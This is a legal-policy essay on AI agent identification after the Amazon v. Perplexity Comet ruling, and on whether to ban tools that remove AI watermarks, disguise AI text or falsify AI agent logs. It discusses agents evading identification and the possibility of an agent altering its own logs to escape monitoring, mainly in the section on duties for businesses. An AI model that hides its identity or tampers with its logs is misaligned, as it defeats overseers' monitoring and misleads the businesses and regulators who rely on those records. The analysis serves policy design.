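Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and bar them from parts of the site that need a login, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its agents were not welcome. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon alleged that it could not tell the assistant's visits from a person's.

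Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's equivalent. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The judge reasoned that the assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order on August 4. According to the court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Because the assistant depends on the user's direction, the court concluded that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with Perplexity's help. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either law. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit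 Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals court ruling on agents and the CFAA.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon can continue its lawsuit without the temporary order. The judges also stressed that their decision was limited, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026). An agent that chose its own tasks and acted without a user's direction might be treated differently.

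Under the ruling, an agent probably isn't hacking if a customer sends it into the customer's own account and it doesn't identify itself, but the ruling doesn't give agents a right to hide their identity. Amazon could still close the accounts of customers who break its terms, though it would lose their business. A website that uses technical barriers to keep out unidentified agents might also sue under section 1201, as Reddit has done against SerpApi.

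A shop that recognises an agent can check for fraud and trace a mistaken order, but it can also block a competitor's agent and leave customers with only the shop's own assistant. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* records that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of hacking law. That reading could have let any website make it a crime to break its terms of service. A ban on tools that hide an agent's identity could give websites similar power, unless it also limited their freedom to turn away identified agents.

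Existing disclosure laws mostly protect people rather than websites. The AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Neither law would normally require a shopping agent to identify itself to a shop's server.

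Congress has banned one form of automated evasion. The BOTS Act of 2016 bans getting around the security measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits, and selling tickets obtained that way. It does not ban supplying software that gets around those measures. The FTC did not bring its first cases until 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. The judgments totaled more than $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only about $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest.

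### A supply ban or a duty on the business

The law could require a business that deploys AI agents to keep them identifiable, preserve their logs and review what they do. If a log were missing or false, a regulator could penalise the business without finding the evasion tool or its maker.

| Who defeats the monitoring | Effect of a supply ban | Effect of a duty on the deploying business |
|---|---|---|
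| The business | Makes ready-made tools harder to buy, but the business can alter its own records with ordinary software | Makes a missing or false log an offence in itself, if a regulator checks |
| An employee | Removes some convenient products | Gives the employer a reason to supervise staff |
| An outsider | Adds little to hacking law | Gives the business a reason to secure its logs |
| The agent | None | Gives the business a reason to store logs where the agent cannot change them |

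American financial regulation shows how such a duty can work. Brokers must preserve their staff's business messages, but many employees discussed business on WhatsApp and other private apps. The Securities and Exchange Commission penalised the firms for failing to keep the messages rather than trying to ban WhatsApp, which has billions of lawful users. By late 2024 it had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties. The duty had apparently not prevented the practice, given how many firms were charged, but the penalties gave firms a strong reason to tighten their controls.

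A duty on deployers also does less harm to toolmakers, because it would leave all their products on sale. A supply ban would have to distinguish tools for disguising agents from the software developers use to imitate human visitors when testing websites, and from privacy tools that may hide which program is making a request.

The duty would put private information at risk, because detailed logs can contain customers' messages or reveal everything an employee did in a day, and thieves could steal them. Small businesses would also need affordable logging systems, and regulators would need enough staff to inspect them. Governments don't always provide those resources, as the Commission's figures on tachograph equipment show.

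The greatest weakness of relying on the business is that the business itself may have something to hide. EU transport law deals with this by making hauliers answerable for their drivers' offences and by having inspectors and approved workshops check the equipment. A supply ban could help by targeting companies that openly sell falsified logs, as the tachograph regulation targets sellers of manipulation devices. But without inspections, a regulator would be unlikely to learn that a business had bought falsified logs.

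Neither approach would do much about people who run an agent at home. Requiring every household to keep six months of logs would be intrusive and almost impossible to enforce. To find out whether such a customer was using an agent, a shop would have to rely on its own checks or serve agents well enough that their users had no reason to hide them.

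## How could a ban be drafted to spare legitimate uses?

A ban on AI evasion tools could spare most legitimate uses if it applied only to businesses that supply such tools for deceiving people. It would not cover most free programs, including the best-known removers of Claude's watermark. The US Constitution would probably allow this ban on supply, but a rule against rewording a text to remove its watermark would be harder to defend.

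### Who has a good reason to remove a mark?

Provenance metadata can expose people who have never used AI. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes a hypothetical case from *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a report by the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising, then sends the clip to a press freedom organisation abroad, intending to stay anonymous, but the file includes her name.

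A program that strips metadata would have protected her. A law that banned all such programs would remove that protection, and the COPIED Act's exception for platforms' own security research would not let a large platform delete her name on her behalf. Repressive governments could make the problem worse. WITNESS warns that a state could make journalists register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials, and that this would need no change to the C2PA specification. The group still supports provenance technology, and in its *Trustworthy by Design*, its AI governance manager, Jacobo Castellanos, argues that the technology should authenticate content and protect the people who make it.

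People who use AI to edit, translate or work around a disability have a different reason to avoid watermarks. They may not mind being identified, but they don't want readers to assume a chatbot did their thinking. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's editor, uses AI to review and edit articles but not to write them. In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), he objects that a watermark reduces many kinds of use to a yes or no, and expects critics of AI to use it against people who did nothing wrong. Fábrega and colleagues record that OpenAI developed a text watermark but did not deploy it, partly because it might stigmatise non-native speakers. In a survey they cite, 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output.

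Researchers need removal tools to find out which watermarks are weak, and the Felten case showed how a legal threat can delay such findings even when nobody sues. Ordinary software also drops metadata as a side effect of other tasks. The messaging app Signal, for example, shrinks and recompresses pictures so that they send quickly. Muffett, in *Digital Rights Management (DRM) doesn't work*, argued that a draft of California's AB 853 would have made this illegal, because it forbade large messaging platforms to strip provenance data, even unknowingly. An app could have complied by signing a record of each change, but it would have needed secret keys, which are hard to protect in open-source software that users can modify. The adopted law covers only knowing removal.

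### Could marks leave out the person's identity?

The filmmaker would not need a remover if the mark recorded how her clip was made but not who made it. C2PA's security guidance allows for this, since a file's signature may belong to a device, a pseudonym or an anonymous signer. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) considers a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show that a picture comes from a known news agency. The agency would rather not know which photographer took it, because a government could force it to reveal the name. Long-established cryptographic methods let any member of a group sign on the group's behalf without revealing which member signed.

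Some lawmakers have moved in the opposite direction. Fábrega and colleagues report that California's SB 942 requires the mark to include the date and time of creation. A Utah law requires AI disclosures to identify "the initial author and creator of the content" and anyone who later changed it. Muffett points out that even without a name, a record of the device, software version and exact time could lead back to one person, because technical details are often unique in combination. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes methods for connecting C2PA to commercial and government identity systems.

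A law could spare most legitimate deletion of metadata by protecting only the record that AI made or altered the content. But many programs delete all of a file's metadata at once, so the law would also have to allow the loss of that record when someone uses such a program for privacy.

Anonymous marks don't help the other groups. Masnick objects to what the mark reveals about the text. A mark that recorded how much AI was used might help. Masnick mentions a website that rates AI use from one to five, and those five levels would fit in three bits. Fábrega and colleagues note that text watermarks can typically carry a few bits. Choosing the level is harder, because Claude's watermark doesn't distinguish a correction from a full draft. Researchers and the makers of messaging apps would need an exemption however little the mark revealed.

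### Is a watermark remover protected speech?

American courts accept that code can be speech, but they allow laws that regulate it because of what it makes a computer do. The idea is often traced to Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish a paper on encryption with his program's source code. Export rules prevented him from publishing the code freely. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the restriction violated the First Amendment, but stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). One judge in the majority added that encryption code also controls computers, and that the First Amendment does not protect that function (IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* quotes the opinion).

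Bernstein's victory carries less legal weight than its reputation suggests. In September 1999, the court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). Before the rehearing took place, the government announced plans to change its rules, and the larger panel never ruled.

*Universal v. Corley*, the 2001 appeal over the DVD-decrypting program DeCSS, is a closer precedent because it concerned a tool that defeats a technical protection. The court treated the program as speech but upheld the ban, reasoning that section 1201 applies to code "solely because of its capacity to instruct a computer", regardless of what a person could learn from reading it.

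Two people later challenged section 1201 in Washington, D.C. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to sell a textbook on security research that included code for bypassing protections. Andrew Huang, an inventor, wanted to sell a device for recording protected video and to publish its code. FindLaw's *Green v. United States Department of Justice* reproduces the appeals court's first decision, from December 2022. The government's lawyer conceded that Green could legally publish the book, even if a reader could assemble a working tool from it. Green therefore had no reason to fear prosecution, and the court turned to Huang.

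It held that section 1201 is "content neutral", meaning that it does not single out code for the ideas it expresses. A content-neutral law has to pass three tests:

- It furthers an important government interest.
- That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
- It restricts speech no more than is essential to the interest.

The court found that section 1201 easily passed, because Huang's device would have defeated almost every system that protects digital video.

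Green and Huang then asked the court to strike the law down for everyone, but Pillard (2024), in *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, refused. Her opinion compares circumvention to trespass rather than reading, and supplying the tools to selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops. To win, Green and Huang had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications far outnumbered its lawful ones, but they did not establish a single unconstitutional application. The ruling still allows people to argue that the law is unconstitutional as applied to them.

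A ban on supplying watermark removers could probably survive a general challenge for the same reasons. A developer who offers a free program for removing text watermarks would have a better individual case than Huang did, because the program adds little to what any chatbot can already do, while Huang's device would have exposed films that were otherwise well protected. The developer could argue that banning the program restricts speech but does little for the government's interest in honest labelling.

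The comparison with trespass works less well for a ban on using these tools on text. Removing a watermark from an essay means choosing different words, which is expression in a way that breaking a film's encryption is not. A law against it would regulate how people phrase their own documents, so a court might well require a stronger justification. A ban limited to fraud would be much safer from legal challenge.

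Courts also disagree about which code the First Amendment covers. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) concerned computer files for printing guns. The appeals court held that "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" falls outside the First Amendment. It upheld the dismissal because the publishers had not explained what their files expressed, although a lower court had invited them to. In April, the court refused to rehear the case, according to *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026).

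In August the publishers asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when the code shows further signs of expression (Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026)). The Court told New Jersey to respond, the gun-rights journalist Cam Edwards reported in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (2026).

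Under the New Jersey ruling, an open-source remover has a better claim to protection as speech than a paid app. Its developer publishes the source code so that other programmers can read, criticise and change it, while a paid app's customers may see only a button. Guillaume Meyer also means his remover as a protest. But *Corley* and *Green* show that a developer can still lose even if a court accepts that the remover is speech.

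### What would each drafting choice do?

Legislators can combine several ways of narrowing a ban, and can also put duties on companies other than the toolmaker.

| Choice | What it covers | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-purpose test | Programs built or sold mainly for evasion | Chatbots and photo editors that do the same job | Disputes over products with several functions |
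| Intent to deceive | People who supply or use a tool to mislead someone | Suppliers who avoid learning what customers do | Longer investigations, because officials must prove a state of mind |
| Commercial supply only | Subscriptions, paid apps and apps that carry advertising | Free code and private copies | Some firms will give the program away and charge for something else |
| Research safe harbour | Nobody, since it only exempts people | Dishonest suppliers who pose as researchers | Officials must judge who is acting in good faith |
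| Duties on app stores and hosts | Tools that people find through a few large companies | Foreign sites and copies people already have | Cautious hosts remove lawful software |
| Duties on AI providers to make marks robust | Accidental loss and casual removal | Determined users and models that add no mark | Worse output, and rules that small developers can't meet |

A primary-purpose test needs to specify whose purpose counts. If liability depends on what customers do, a developer can become liable because strangers misuse the program. Germany's court avoided this by reading section 202c to depend on the purpose the developer outwardly showed for the program. But under that reading, a seller can reduce its risk by rewriting its advertisements.

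A requirement of intent to deceive does the most to protect editors, translators and filmmakers, provided the law defines deception. A job applicant who removes the watermark from an essay misleads an employer who wanted unaided work, whereas someone who removes one from a birthday poem misleads nobody who was owed the truth. The law could separate these cases by asking whether a statute, contract or published rule required honesty about AI.

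Limiting a ban to commercial supply would spare volunteers, who have the least money for lawyers and were among the first to take down their work in Germany. It would also avoid many difficult First Amendment cases. But the law would have to treat advertising income as commercial, or sellers would stop charging and run ads instead.

In the 2024 *Green* ruling, Judge Pillard observes that exemptions written in advance may deter lawful activity less than a defence available only after someone is sued, because they give clearer notice. A safe harbour should therefore describe the protected work in the statute and expressly include sharing tools. Requiring researchers to get official approval first would be legally risky in the United States, because publishing a research paper is expressive. The court accepted the exemption process in section 1201 because breaking a digital lock is not usually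 expressive.

For hosts, the main drafting choice is whether they must remove a tool after a complaint or only after a court order. Acting on complaints is faster, but it lets complainants take down lawful software, as record companies briefly did with youtube-dl. Waiting for a court protects developers better, but a humaniser may have changed several times by then. The rules become much broader if hosts must also police AI models. Ball warned in *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* that AB 3211 could have forced Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to take down most of its generative models because they did not add watermarks.

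AB 3211 also shows how a robustness duty can go wrong. It would have required watermarks "as difficult to remove as possible", which Ball criticised for ignoring every other aim and setting a target that would change with each new technique. Fábrega and colleagues give the extreme example of a visible watermark that is most robust when it covers the whole picture. Ball also feared that the bill would create false confidence. It would have required large platforms to label uploads, so a fake stripped of its watermark might have been labelled authentic. A duty that allows for cost and feasibility, as the EU's does, avoids the worst of these problems but is harder to enforce.

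### An illustrative clause and five cases

The following clause is an illustration of how some of these choices might fit together. No legislature has proposed it.

A ban could prohibit a business from supplying or advertising a tool whose main use is to remove AI marks, make AI-written text pass as human writing, or hide or falsify the record of an AI agent's actions. It would apply only if the business promotes the tool for deceiving people or knows that its customers mainly use it to deceive people. An AI mark would mean a watermark, label or metadata entry showing that AI made or altered content, but not information that could identify a person. Deceiving would mean misleading someone about AI's part in something when a law, contract or published rule requires honesty about it. The ban would not cover using a tool, or making, sharing or publishing one in good faith to test or improve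 marks, detectors or monitoring. A court could order a business to stop and to pay a civil penalty, and a host or app store would have to stop offering a tool within seven days of learning that a court had found its supply unlawful.

The clause leaves out any duty on AI providers, because the EU and California already have one.

A phone's screenshot function is the easiest case. It always drops provenance metadata, and the phone's maker surely knows this, but people mostly use it to save what is on their screens. The maker would violate the clause only by selling something different, such as an app advertised for passing off AI pictures as photographs.

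A free, open-source remover would usually fall outside the clause because its developer is not running a business. This becomes doubtful if the developer accepts donations, sells a more convenient version or uses the program to attract consulting work. Even then, officials would have to prove part (b). A name like Watermarks Remover promotes removal, but removing a mark deceives nobody unless some rule required honesty, and the developer may know nothing about the people who use the program. A company that put the same code into a paid app and advertised it as a way to fool editors would be liable.

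The clause would cover a paid humaniser advertised to students as a way to hand in a chatbot's essay undetected. If the seller instead advertised protection from false accusations, officials would need evidence of what customers mainly do with the tool, such as internal surveys or records of the text they paste in. Some of that evidence would be ambiguous. A student who runs their own essay through a humaniser has an honest reason, but the humaniser is AI, so the student may have broken a rule against using AI to write. The clause doesn't settle whether such a student counts as deceiving the university.

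Research code published in good faith is exempt, even if thousands of people download it and some use it to cheat. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that sells "robustness testing" to anyone who pays. Its customers might include AI developers trying to improve a watermark and fraudsters checking that a fake will go undetected. A court could consider whether the company vets its customers and reports the weaknesses it finds, but a small firm would not know in advance how much vetting is enough.

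A program sold to falsify agent logs seems the clearest target, since a false log has few honest uses outside testing. But the clause applies only if somebody was owed an honest record. It would cover a bank that must keep logs for its regulator, but not a person who edits the log of a home shopping assistant. Until more laws or contracts require agent logs, a seller could argue that most customers don't owe anyone an honest record. The clause may also miss a logging system with editable entries, because falsification is not the system's main use.

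### Ban the tools or punish only deception?

The best argument for banning the supply of these tools is that sellers have to advertise, so they are easier to find than successful deception, which is rarely discovered. A shopper may never learn that a product photograph was fake, but a regulator could stop the company that sold the watermark remover without tracing any particular fake. The argument is strongest for tools that falsify logs or remove image watermarks, because most buyers could not easily do either themselves, and weakest for text tools.

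Those who would punish only deceptive use can reply that the harm comes from the lie, whatever the software. A rule against deception would cover people who deceive by asking a chatbot for a paraphrase, cropping out a label or rewriting an essay by hand, whom a ban on supplying tools would miss. Courts would not have to decide what a program is mainly for. Filmmakers, translators and researchers could use any tool they liked, and developers could publish code without asking a lawyer. The rule would also raise fewer constitutional problems, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud.

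The drawback is that officials and universities would have to detect the deception, which these tools make difficult. A legislature could help them a little without banning any software. It could allow courts to treat the deliberate removal of a watermark as evidence of intent, or to increase the penalty for a fraud that involved it. A seller who removed the watermark from a fake photograph before using it to defraud a customer could then face a heavier sentence, and traces of the removal might help prove that the seller had planned the fraud.
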